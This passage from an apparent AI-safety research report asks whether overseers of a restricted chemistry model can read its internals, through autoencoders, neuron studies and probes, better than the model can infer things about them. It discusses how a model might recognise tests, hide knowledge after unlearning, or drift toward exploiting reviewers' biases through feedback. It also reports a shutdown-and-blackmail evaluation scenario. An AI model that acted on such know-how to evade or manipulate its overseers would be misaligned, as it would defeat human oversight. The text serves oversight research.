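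The labels came from Swiss-Prot, a reviewed protein database, and covered 433 concepts such as binding sites and structural motifs. A feature counted as matching a concept if its F1 exceeded 0.5 on 25,000 proteins and again on another 25,000. In the best layer, 2,548 features passed, covering up to 143 concepts. At most 46 of the original 320 dimensions passed in any layer, covering 15 concepts. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and repeated the procedure, no features matched a biological concept, although hundreds still matched individual amino acids. The biological features therefore came from what the model had learned, while some of the amino acid features came from the input itself.

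The scoring was generous because it counted a domain as found if a feature was active anywhere in it. One feature is active on just two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region several hundred amino acids long. Counting every amino acid would give this feature a recall of 0.011 and an F1 of about 0.02, but under the rule used, both are 1.0. The rule makes sense for features that are narrower than the database's labels, but a feature with a high score may represent only part of what the label describes.

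Simon and Zou tested whether features affected behaviour using collagen-like sequences, in which the amino acid glycine occurs at every third position. When they strengthened features for this repeating pattern at a single glycine, the model became more likely to predict another glycine three places later. Features for glycine in general affected only the position where the researchers changed them. This is good evidence that the two kinds of feature do different things, but the experiment covered one very simple pattern, and the team thought steering more complex concepts would be hard.

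The later paper *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses an autoencoder for a protein model with six billion parameters, about 750 times as many as Simon and Zou's. GPT-5 agents, filling the role of the reference model in the chemistry example, have written descriptions for all 16,384 of the autoencoder's features, including 2,984 for sites where other molecules bind and 1,189 for catalytic function.

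The same approach works on models trained on DNA. Evo 2, described in *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), was trained on nine trillion DNA base pairs. The interpretability company Goodfire and the Arc Institute trained an autoencoder on one of its layers. They found features for the coding and non-coding stretches of genes, for mutations that shift how a gene is read, and for prophages, which are viral genomes embedded in bacterial ones. Some of these features also marked genes in the woolly mammoth's genome, which was not in the training data. According to *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, autoencoder features were easier to interpret than Evo 2's raw activity in 42 of 55 tests on human genome annotations.

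*Decode-gLM* (2025) bears most directly on restricted models. It examined a genome model called Nucleotide Transformer, whose developers had left viral genomes out of the training data. The researchers still found features for viral elements, including a stretch of cytomegalovirus DNA that boosts gene activity, and traced the signal to contamination in the reference databases. Reading the model's internals therefore revealed that the attempt to exclude viruses had partly failed. Overseers of the chemistry model would want to check in the same way whether it had learned about people, the subject they meant to exclude. The viral case was easier, though, because biologists already had labels for the viral sequences and knew what they were looking for.

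### Reading single neurons

An autoencoder takes time to train, and its features may not be the ones the original network uses. Researchers adopted autoencoders largely because individual neurons, the basic units inside a network, seemed impossible to interpret. One neuron in an early image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons.

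In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that this explanation was mostly wrong. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and helped propose the explanation, now thinks that neurons usually group related things and grow outwards from a core meaning. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles". About 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that the figure depends on how many weak activations are counted and what is regarded as a single thing.

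Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, and now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 from the same model. The tools and the standard both changed between the two counts, so it is hard to say how much of the rise is real.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) put neuron descriptions through tests that loosely worded ones are less likely to pass. Research agents wrote a description of each neuron in another Qwen model, and a second model used it to predict the neuron's behaviour. The second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. When the team switched a neuron off and substituted simulated activity, the substitute repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage.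 The agents also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens (words or parts of words).

Work published by Anthropic supports the same conclusion. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to a language model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons were as sparse a basis for explaining a model's computation as autoencoder features.

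Other researchers are less convinced. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* assumes that each neuron contributes to several features, in ways that depend on context. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found Cammarata's work interesting but said it did not significantly change the big picture of interpretability. He also objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely.

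Simon and Zou's low count for ESM-2 does not settle the dispute, because the "neurons" in their comparison were dimensions of the embeddings, whereas Cammarata and the others studied units inside the network's processing layers. If single neurons turn out to be readable in science models too, overseers could name them directly, without an autoencoder. So far, the neuron studies cover models trained on human text or pictures, where readers can expect to recognise many of the concepts. A model trained only on atoms and forces may have neurons with equally clear-cut meanings that few people would recognise.

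### What an audit of outputs can miss

Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the general argument for white-box access before these results, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They argued that auditors who can only send inputs and collect outputs have difficulty finding rare failures, because the most efficient searches for bad inputs use the model's gradients, which measure how small changes to an input affect the output. Such auditors also can't trace a failure to a particular component, or train the model a little further to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show.

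The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a method that Anthropic used on its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. One network turns a vector of internal activity into an English description, and another has to rebuild the vector from that description. In one test, the model was given information that an engineer planned to shut it down, and it had the chance to use blackmail. It declined on ethical grounds and did not mention that the situation might be a test, but the descriptions of its activity included "safety evaluation context". Across 16 evaluations, the descriptions showed recognition of a test more than 5 per cent of the time in ten cases, while the rate in the model's own statements was near zero in most of them. An auditor who read only the model's words would have missed this recognition. If a restricted model ever began to represent its checkers, its output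 might reveal even less, since it doesn't write in words.

A model's outputs can also make it seem to lack knowledge that it still has. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined language models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and examining the neurons helped to show how. Anyone who restricts a model by suppressing what it knows about people after training faces the same problem, because the model could fail every question about human psychology and still have the knowledge.

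Shone and Dunlap also found that neurons helped auditors discover hidden behaviours that a model had learned in further training. Their method compares each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. Overseers who train a restricted model themselves could save copies during training and make similar comparisons to see both when and where a new feature appeared.

### Microscope AI

Overseers normally read a model's internals to check it before using it for something else. In the same overview that described STEM AI, Hubinger discussed a different use called *microscope AI*, which he credits to the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. Developers train a model to predict some body of data, use transparency tools to verify that it is not searching for ways to achieve a goal, and then study what it has learned. People apply that knowledge themselves and never ask the model to act.

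In a roughly similar case, Goodfire reports that researchers studying a model of epigenomic data, which records chemical marks that affect how genes work, found a previously unknown class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. The biomarkers appeared as a clean curve in the model's internal space. The model was useful because it had learned a pattern that people had not noticed, and researchers could test the pattern by ordinary biological methods.

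Microscope AI favours overseers because people learn from the model's internals instead of using its outputs. In Kumar and Garrabrant's transit system example, the danger comes from designs that appeal to the judges' blind spots. If people take no designs from the model, it has far fewer ways to exploit anything it might infer about them. Overseers also gain from every feature they manage to read, whether or not it is relevant to safety. But many jobs need a system that produces answers quickly or acts by itself, and microscope AI will not satisfy developers who want one. The proposal also assumes that people can understand the most valuable things a model has learned, which may be false.

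### Features that people have no name for

Fewer than 20 per cent of the features that Simon and Zou found across ESM-2's layers matched concepts in the Swiss-Prot database. To describe more of them, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a table of proteins for each feature, with database information and the feature's strength on each protein. Claude wrote a description and then used it to predict the feature's strength on other proteins. Over 1,200 features, the median correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.72, so a typical description explained only about half of the variation. Features that matched no database label well were described almost as successfully as those that did.

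Chess is a harder case. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without any human games, so it too is a restricted model of a sort. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people had not already developed. They began with positions where its search preferred one line of play to another, and found directions in its internal activity that separated the better line from the worse one. They kept a direction only if training on examples of its concept improved a weaker version of AlphaZero at related positions, and if the concept fitted AlphaZero's own games better than human ones.

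Four leading grandmasters then solved positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred moves in them, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones. Nobody defined the concepts for them in words, so they seem to have learned something from examples alone.

This is encouraging but limited evidence against the worry that people won't be able to understand a restricted model's concepts. The experiment had only four players and no comparison group, and some of the improvement could have come from practice. The players were also among the best in the world, and the researchers had excluded every concept that a weaker program could not learn. The experiment therefore shows that some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts can be taught, but not what share of them. In a restricted model for chemistry, the concepts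 that fail such a filter might be the ones overseers most need to understand.

### Labels that fit the examples and still mislead

A feature can match its label on every example tested so far and still represent something else, which wider testing can reveal. For example, *LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested Evo 2's prophage feature on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages. In some genomes the feature identified the prophages cleanly, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Its accuracy averaged 0.636 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activity with labelled examples. "Prophage" is evidently a useful label for the feature, but an overseer who had seen only the cleanest genomes would trust it too much.

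Probes can mislead in a similar way, because a classifier may succeed by using the input itself rather than anything the model has learned. Lindsey and colleagues checked for this by fitting probes to untrained versions of the same models. For GENERanno, a probe that separated viral from bacterial DNA scored 0.979 with the trained model and 0.418 with random weights. Most of the signal came from training, but the untrained network still scored well above zero. Goodfire has found that Evo 2's activity reflects the tree of life, with species arranged along a curved surface. This striking result needs similar controls, since related species have similar DNA and a model could place them close together without representing their ancestry.

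A description based only on what activates a neuron may miss what the neuron does. In the language model Llama 3.1, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that makes the name "John" more likely both in a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of what activates the neuron does not mention John. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado with a second, rare role concerning tornadoes, and they accept that some neurons really have several meanings.

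Overseers have two good ways to guard against wrong labels. They can choose test cases for which the rival explanations predict different activity, and they can change the feature and watch the result. Suppose the chemistry model has a feature that matches the label "dangerous". It might track violent reactions or what people fear. Sodium cyanide is a feared poison but not an explosive, so the feature's activity on compounds like this would help show which one it tracks. If the feature followed only reactivity, the overseers could stop worrying that the model had picked up a human attitude.

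The same difficulty is worse for the feature that matters most, a representation of the overseers' approval. If the model proposes new compounds, overseers could look for this feature by measuring the quality of past proposals and testing whether the model's activity helps predict which ones reviewers accepted, beyond what quality alone predicts. But a positive result might only mean that reviewers like symmetrical molecules and that the model represents symmetry, as any chemistry model should. The overseers would then have to alter the direction they had found and check whether reviewers liked the model's proposals less even though their quality hadn't dropped. Even that would leave some doubt, since removing the model's representation of symmetry could have the same effect.

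### Having to read nearly everything

An overseer has to read almost all of a model to be sure it knows nothing about people, while the model may need only one useful inference. Nanda raises a version of this worry in the Hindustan Times article, which is that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand everything it does. In Nanda's deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

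This is difficult because there are so many features to label and combinations to test. If overseers mislabelled just 1 per cent of the 16,384 features in the large protein model's autoencoder, 164 labels would be wrong. Those features form about 134 million pairs. Testing every pair with a false-alarm rate of one in a million would still flag about 134 meaningless pairs, and an important combination might involve more than two features.

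Average measures of success do little to show whether overseers have missed something rare. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations they studied in each run of the model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. Overseers can therefore understand most of what the model does by studying the strong activations. But an inference about reviewers that mattered once in ten thousand cases would barely affect the average error, and could be among the weak activations that overseers ignored. Autoencoders have a similar gap, since they reconstruct a model's activity only approximately and whatever they leave out has no feature to label.

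Cammarata is more hopeful. *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Cammarata comparing interpretability to a jigsaw puzzle, where each piece in place limits what the remaining pieces can be. On this view, understanding a whole network may be easier than picking out one vague concept such as deception. Larger models also tend to have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. If this is right, reading a model gets easier as the work goes on, and a feature that made no sense among well-understood neighbours would stand out.

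Because a restricted model's domain is small, overseers could also narrow their search to features that chemistry does not explain. They may need to notice only one part of a dangerous inference to prompt a closer look. If an inference depended on three features and the overseers had read a random 90 per cent of the dictionary, the chance of having missed all three would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. But they could read a feature without recognising its role, since each of the three might look like ordinary chemistry by itself. These approaches make overseers more likely to catch a problem, but no method described here proves that a model has no knowledge of people.

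### How much of this depends on convergence

Most of these techniques would work even if separately trained models had little in common. A probe, for example, needs only labelled inputs and access to one model, so it doesn't depend on whether another model represents those inputs similarly.

The two can differ widely. For example, suppose two models each represent four compounds as points in a plane, and only the first two compounds contain a nitro group.

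| Compound | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nitro compound 1 | (10, 0) | (6, 0) |
| Nitro compound 2 | (10, 1) | (6, 10) |
| Other compound 1 | (0, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Other compound 2 | (0, 1) | (4, 10) |

Each nitro compound is nearest to the other nitro compound in Model A, but to a compound without a nitro group in Model B. No compound has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the models' neighbour score with k = 1 is zero. Yet in both models, a compound contains a nitro group if its first number is above 5, and a probe could learn this rule from a few labels.

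The MACE-OFF chemistry models may be a real example of this. They predicted energies well although their representations looked unlike those of other strong models. Overseers could probably still fit probes for familiar chemical properties to them, though Edamadaka and colleagues did not test this. Moving a trained probe from one model to another, however, does require similar representations. Usama and Chang found that a classifier trained on one language model's activity did barely better than a simple guess on others.

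A probe still requires the model to draw the distinction that the label records, even if the model's distances between things differ from people's. When Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights, the biological features disappeared, and no number of Swiss-Prot labels could bring them back. The chemistry model probably draws the same distinctions as people among bonds and reactions, which are useful for both to track. It is much less likely to draw distinctions about trust or embarrassment, and if it doesn't, overseers can't find them with a probe.

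White-box access and labels give the overseer a large advantage over an isolated model, which has no labels and cannot inspect its overseers. This advantage depends mainly on premise 3 of the five-step argument and would remain if premise 1 were false. It supports the claim that overseers can learn more about the model than the model can learn about them. It gives much less support to the claim that overseers gain more *from shared structure*, because much of what they gain does not use that structure.

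Shared representations are more useful to overseers when a feature has no existing label. Databases cover only what people have thought to record, and most of the features in ESM-2 matched no entry. If several well-understood chemistry models had a similar feature, overseers could borrow its description and test it on the restricted model, rather than interpret every new system from scratch. A feature that appeared in the restricted model but in no related model would also be worth examining early, although narrow training data could produce harmless features like this.

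## What an isolated model could infer about people from traces in its data

According to premise 4, the isolated model has no human-side space to match against its own, and no anchor. But even data about atoms or numbers come from people, who decided what to measure and how to record it. Kumar and Garrabrant pointed out that abstract tasks such as puzzles carry information about their designers, especially if the designers meant the puzzles to stand for problems that people care about. With enough of these traces, a restricted model might learn about people without receiving human text.

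### What different traces reveal

A trace might give the model structure about people, meaning a pattern that depends on what people are like or what they want. It might also give the model an anchor, though some traces give neither.

Notation and units are mostly conventions. If every energy in the chemistry model's data has two decimal places, the model could learn that whatever recorded them counts in tens. This would be useless to a model with no information about human hands, because it could not connect counting in tens to having ten fingers. The conventions would matter more if the model later received human text, which would use the same digits and units. These could then act as anchors, like the identically spelled words in the translation experiments.

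The problems chemists chose to work on reveal more. A collection full of painkillers, dyes and battery materials has a different mix of compounds from one produced at random, and the difference reflects what chemists wanted. But a model couldn't infer from the mix who the chemists were or what a painkiller is for.

Instruments leave gaps and noise in data. A database will have few measurements of compounds that fall apart before anyone can handle them, and perhaps many taken near room temperature. A model might infer something from this about people's equipment and the conditions they live in, but very little about their minds.

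If the data include human proteins or the effects of compounds on human cells, the model could learn detailed information about human bodies. Data on compounds that act on the brain come closest to information about minds, but how tightly a molecule binds to a receptor does not reveal what a person believes or would approve of.

| Trace | Structure about people? | Anchor? |
|---|---|---|
| Notation and units | Very little | Only if human text reaches the model |
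| Choice of problems | Yes, about interests and goals | No |
| Instrument limits | A little, about equipment and surroundings | No |
| Human biology | Yes, about bodies | Only if the data include names or descriptions |

These entries are inferences, and the best experimental evidence concerns the choice of problems.

### Molecules that identify their makers

Blevins and Quigley (2025), in *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, tested whether a program could identify who made a molecule from its structure. They linked molecules in ChEMBL, a public database of the biological activity of drug-like molecules, to 1,815 prolific authors. They trained a simple classifier on some of the molecules and tested it on others with different core frameworks. Its first guess was right for 27 per cent of the test molecules, and its top five guesses included the right author for 60 per cent. Guessing from how often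 each author appeared would have scored 0.03 and 0.15 per cent.

The classifier's log-loss, which is lower when it assigns more probability to the right answer, was 3.66, compared with 7.53 for the frequency-based guess. So knowing a molecule's structure removes roughly half of the uncertainty about who made it.

Blevins and Quigley then trained another model to predict whether a molecule would be active against a given protein. This model received the protein's identifier and the classifier's probabilities for 1,815 authors, but not the molecule's structure. It scored 0.652 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a similar model that did receive the structure scored 0.656. They conclude that a model can predict activity largely by learning which groups work on which targets.

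That conclusion may be too strong. Simple classifiers could recover many details of a molecule's structure from its author probabilities, with a median score of about 0.9 on the same scale. The author-only model may therefore have based its predictions partly on chemical structure, which it received in compressed form through the author probabilities.

An isolated model would also lack the author labels. It might notice that molecules fall into families, but it would have no particular reason to think that a family belonged to a research group, since molecules also form families for purely chemical reasons. The experiment shows that molecular data contains information about people, but not that a model could recognise it as being about people.

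How much a model benefits from tracking people's habits also depends on its training task. A molecule's activity against a protein doesn't depend on who made it, but the published record of activity does, because chemists test the compounds they expect to work. Tracking chemists' habits therefore helps somewhat in predicting that record. It would help the chemistry model in the running example much less, because that model predicts forces and energies, which follow from the positions of the atoms.

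Kumar and Garrabrant expected an AI trained in a virtual environment generated by a program to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video that people made. Developers could apply this idea to chemistry by generating molecules with a fixed rule instead of taking them from the literature, though somebody would still have to choose the rule.

### Preferences implicit in the state of the world

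People's choices also leave traces in the things around them. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a house of cards. Someone must have built it, and nobody would have put in the effort without caring about the result, so a visitor knows not to knock it down.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm. A robot enters a room where a person, Alice, has been acting for some time. It sees only the current state of the room, s₀, and tries to infer θ, a list of numbers for how much Alice values each feature of the room. For each candidate θ, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have ended in s₀:

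P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(history | θ)

It then picks the θ that makes s₀ most probable.

Suppose a vase stands in the middle of a room, half of the equally short routes across the room would break it, and Alice has crossed five times. The vase would certainly have survived if she cared about it, but would have survived with probability only (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, if she didn't. A robot that began with even odds and finds the vase intact should be 97 per cent sure that she cares. If Alice had never crossed the room, the intact vase would be no evidence of whether she cares.

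In small simulated rooms, the algorithm inferred that the robot should avoid the vase, harvest apples (because some were already in a basket) and keep a toy train supplied with batteries. It failed to make the inference about the vase when it was given Alice's starting position and the vase was far from any route she would have taken.

Shah and colleagues gave the algorithm the rules by which the room changes, a list of relevant features, and a model of how Alice chooses. A chemistry model would be surprisingly well equipped with rules of the first kind, because it has learned physics. If two compounds are, as far as physics goes, equally stable and equally easy to form, but one appears 50 times as often in the training data, something other than physics must explain the difference.

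The model might even have a suitable mathematical form for the explanation. In Shah and colleagues' model of Alice, the chance of an action rises exponentially with its value to her. Physical chemists use a similar rule for how likely a molecule is to be in a state, given the state's energy. A model could therefore account for the surplus by adding an "energy" term for each compound, which would be a crude, unlabeled record of human preferences. This is speculative, and it would apply mainly to a model trained to generate typical compounds. A model trained only to predict energies would not need to learn how common each compound is.

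The extra term would also be ambiguous. The compound might be common because it is useful, cheap or easy to store, or because somebody copied its record many times. Even with a model of Alice, the algorithm could barely tell whether she wanted the train to run or wanted to get rid of batteries. And some preferences leave no trace of this kind. Shah and colleagues note that people want oxygen in the atmosphere but did not put it there.

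### How a language model worked out that a city was Paris

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) provides striking evidence that a model can infer something it was never told. It examines whether removing a dangerous fact from a language model's training data is enough to keep the model from learning it when hints remain scattered through other documents.

In one experiment, the researchers gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337". They then trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on statements of the distance or compass direction between a coded city and a known one. They compared each coded city with 500 known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. They added an error of up to 200 kilometres to each distance, rounded it to the nearest hundred, and converted about half of the distances to miles. There were about 5,000 statements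 about each coded city, and none gave its real name.

When asked which city a code stood for, the trained models were right 56 per cent of the time on average. They could also answer questions that referred to a city by its code. When the researchers asked which of five foods was common in such a city, and the other four came from neighbouring countries, the models gave the right food an average probability of 57 per cent. They did this without writing out any reasoning.

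When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 that had not been trained on them, it did no better than the baseline. The trained models therefore probably worked out the cities during training rather than when they answered. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

This seems to count against premise 4, because distances are very unlike human text, but distances identify a place only when combined with a labelled map. Suppose three known towns lie at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 8) on a map, and an unknown town is 5 kilometres from each. The unknown town must be at (3, 4), and anyone with a labelled map can look up its name. Without the map, the distances show only how the four towns are arranged.

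GPT-3.5 already had the labelled map, because its earlier training covered where Santiago and Kinshasa are, what people eat in France, and which cities are famous. In this report's terms, the 500 known cities were anchors, and the model's pretrained knowledge of geography was a human-side space in which it had to place one missing point. The researchers also included an instruction with every statement explaining that the codes stood for real cities.

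The models' mistakes are further evidence of this. If the coded city was Ankara, the models tended to say Istanbul, even when the researchers supplied distances to nearby Turkish cities, because their earlier training overrode the new evidence.

The experiment therefore gives strong reason for caution about removing individual facts from a model that otherwise knows a lot about people, but it is much weaker evidence about a model that has neither the anchors nor the human-side space.

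### What later experiments add

Later work mostly supports this reading. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied what changes inside a model when it learns to make such inferences. They repeated the city task and several others with Google's Gemma 3 12B. In many cases, the extra training did little more than add one fixed vector to the model's internal activity. They suggest that the original model already represents the relevant concept and that the vector steers the model toward it.

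One of their results complicates this account. The obvious vector for turning "City 12345" into London is the model's activity for London minus its activity for the code name. The learned vectors usually differed greatly from this one, and from each other when the team repeated the training. So there may be many ways to reach a concept, or the explanation may be incomplete.

In a LessWrong discussion of *Connecting the Dots*, one reader similarly proposed that everything is in place before the extra training except a single connection. Another worried that once a model has learned one implicit pattern, later training can build others on it, and people might not know what any of them are. One of the paper's researchers replied that the models were much more reliable at predicting their training data than at putting what they had learned into words.

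Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, came closer to testing what happens when the human-side information is missing. They trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, such as Pangolin, which always answers in German. They then showed it examples of a chatbot's behaviour and asked it for its own name. It clearly identified Pangolin but struggled with the other two. Control models that had never seen the descriptions could not name any of them, since nobody could guess the name "Pangolin" from German answers. An isolated model would face the same difficulty, because it could learn a pattern of behaviour but have no way to find out what people call it.

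Inferences of this kind can also be wrong. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that language models link concepts that occur together, whether or not one causes the other. This produces correct generalisations when the link is causal and false beliefs when it isn't. A model that learned about people from traces alone would have few ways to tell the two apart.

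Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, acknowledges that researchers often can't be sure whether a model has reasoned its way to an answer or memorised it. But the capacity for unwritten reasoning seems to be growing. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates that the length of task that leading language models can complete with a 50% success rate, without writing out their reasoning, has doubled about every 373 days and now exceeds three minutes. Overseers of an isolated model therefore could not assume that it would leave a written record of any inferences it made about them.

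### Maps without place names

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small networks from scratch, so they had no pretrained knowledge. The training data consisted of geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or the angle that three of them form. Each city was identified only by a code such as c_0865, and the data contained no coordinates, names or sentences.

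The networks still learned the map, and a simple probe could recover most cities' positions from a network's internal activity. In a network trained on all seven kinds of question, a standard method for flattening data into a picture produced a recognisable map of the world. Networks trained on different sets of questions also developed similar representations, as long as each learned at least two kinds.

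Premise 4 predicts this for an isolated model. The network had detailed structure, but only someone who had seen an atlas could recognise the continents. Park chose cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, so the network had in effect learned a map of where people live. It could not have inferred that the points were cities or that anybody lived in them.

Park also added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic to the fully trained network. When the network learned the cities only from distances, it could answer questions about their distances but could not use the cities in the other tasks. Learning them from angles helped with every task. GPT-3.5, by contrast, could infer from a city's distances and directions that its food was French. The two models differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the contrast fits the view that much of GPT-3.5's success came from what it had already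 learned.

We can easily underestimate how much structure a model has if we look only at its behaviour. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained a model on routes through Manhattan and concluded from its behaviour that it was very far from recovering the street map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) looked inside one of these models, trained on random walks, and found a highly faithful map. The model had the knowledge despite its poor answers, as did the language models trained to forget hazardous knowledge.

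A model can also have a representation without being able to use it fully. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (February 2026) found that even leading reasoning models did not completely solve tasks that required them to apply a structure they had just learned from the prompt. Newer models may do better.

### The octopus and the alien message

Two well-known thought experiments pull in opposite directions on how much a mind could learn from limited data.

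In the first, from Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can impersonate one of the islanders. This works for small talk. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has no idea what to say, because it has never connected words with things. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning.

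The experiments on unpaired alignment suggest a reply, because the octopus has its own experience to match with the messages. It knows about fish, water and currents, so it could look for words that relate to one another as these things do, and work out what "fish" means. The words for sticks and bears would be harder to work out. Philosophers still debate what the internal vectors of a model trained only on text can be about, and *The Vector Grounding Problem*, by Coelho Mollo and Millière, takes up this question.

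Unlike the octopus, the chemistry model has data about things but can't intercept people's messages, as long as its isolation holds.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, made the case for worrying in a 2008 story called *That Alien Message*. Its characters live in a simulation and think far faster than the beings who run it. They notice the stars flickering in a pattern, work out that the pattern encodes pictures of another universe, and infer a great deal about its physics from a handful of frames. Eventually they get the outsiders to act on their behalf. Yudkowsky also claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

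The natural objection is that thinking faster does not add information to the data. When new data arrive, the odds between two hypotheses change by this factor:

P(data | H₁) / P(data | H₂)

If both hypotheses predict the data equally well, the factor is 1 and the odds don't change, however long the reasoner thinks. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's claim about the apple, because considering a hypothesis is easier than establishing it. But to exploit its reviewers' blind spots, a model would need to establish which hypothesis about them was true.

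The objection is limited because weak clues add up. A hundred independent clues that each favour one hypothesis by a factor of just 1.1 together favour it by a factor of nearly 14,000. Training can combine evidence in this way. In another of Treutlein and colleagues' experiments, models saw individual flips of a coin that landed on its favoured side either 70 or 80 per cent of the time. Telling the two apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 flips. The researchers could tell from the trained models' answers which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models had seen. However, traces of people in chemical data are unlikely to be independent, since they come from the same few thousand laboratories, and the hypotheses to compare would be much less clearly defined than the two coins.

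The people in Yudkowsky's story also have the advantage of already knowing what a message is, what a picture is, and what it is like to deal with another mind. The chemistry model would have to come up with the idea of a mind before it could collect evidence about one. A model trained on all of mathematics would be better off, because game theory describes agents who choose according to their preferences and try to predict each other. Developers who wanted to keep a mathematics model ignorant of people might have to think hard about whether to include game theory in its training data.

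### Influence without translation

An isolated model might be able to influence people without learning human concepts. It may only need to learn how its outputs change what happens next.

Bee orchids, for example, have flowers that look and smell enough like female bees that males try to mate with them and carry away pollen. The orchid has no concept of a bee. Flowers that attracted bees left more offspring, which was enough to produce the resemblance.

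Something similar could happen to the chemistry model if it received feedback. Suppose it proposes compounds, and reviewers accept 60 per cent of the symmetrical ones and 40 per cent of equally good asymmetrical ones. If training rewards acceptance, the model will drift towards symmetrical compounds, and so learn its overseers' bias without having to represent a reviewer. By the usual statistical standards, about 95 proposals of each kind would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

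Matching theory offers no protection here, because no matching is required. This is the most serious problem for premise 4, since the premise could be true of a model that was still learning to exploit people.

The answer depends on whether the model receives feedback. A model trained only to predict learns from a fixed record. Its prediction of one molecule's energy doesn't change the next molecule in the record, and training rewards only accuracy. Training never compares the effects of different outputs, so it doesn't favor outputs that affect people in a particular way, and influence like the orchid's can't begin to develop.

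It isn't always obvious which kind of model one has. If the fixed record includes reviewers' past decisions, a pure predictor can learn what reviewers accept. What it learned would be a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense, and would affect which compounds are proposed if someone later used the predictor to choose them. A predictor also starts to receive feedback if its developers retrain it on data that its earlier outputs influenced.

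Developers also give feedback when they discard model versions whose outputs look wrong. A rough calculation supports Kumar and Garrabrant's view that this feedback is weaker than feedback during operation. Choosing one of eight versions conveys at most three bits of information about the developers' judgement, so twenty rounds convey at most 60 bits. Accepting or rejecting 100,000 individual outputs could convey up to 100,000 bits. Sixty bits could still be enough to favour a version with one convenient bias. The 60-bit limit applies only to choices between finished versions, and developers who rewrite the training data or code after each failure add much more of their own judgement.

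A very capable model might still guess, from general principles, that something reads its outputs and acts on them. Without feedback, it could not test the guess or find out which outputs had which effects. If it acted on the guess anyway, the overseers would have a chance to notice its first attempts before it could learn from their reaction.

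## How the overseer's advantage changes as traces and capability grow

Step 5 of the argument, that the overseer gains more, holds as long as the restricted model lacks anchors, a human-side space and feedback from people. More traces in the training data could supply some of these. A more capable model could also make better use of the traces it already has.

### How much information the model lacks

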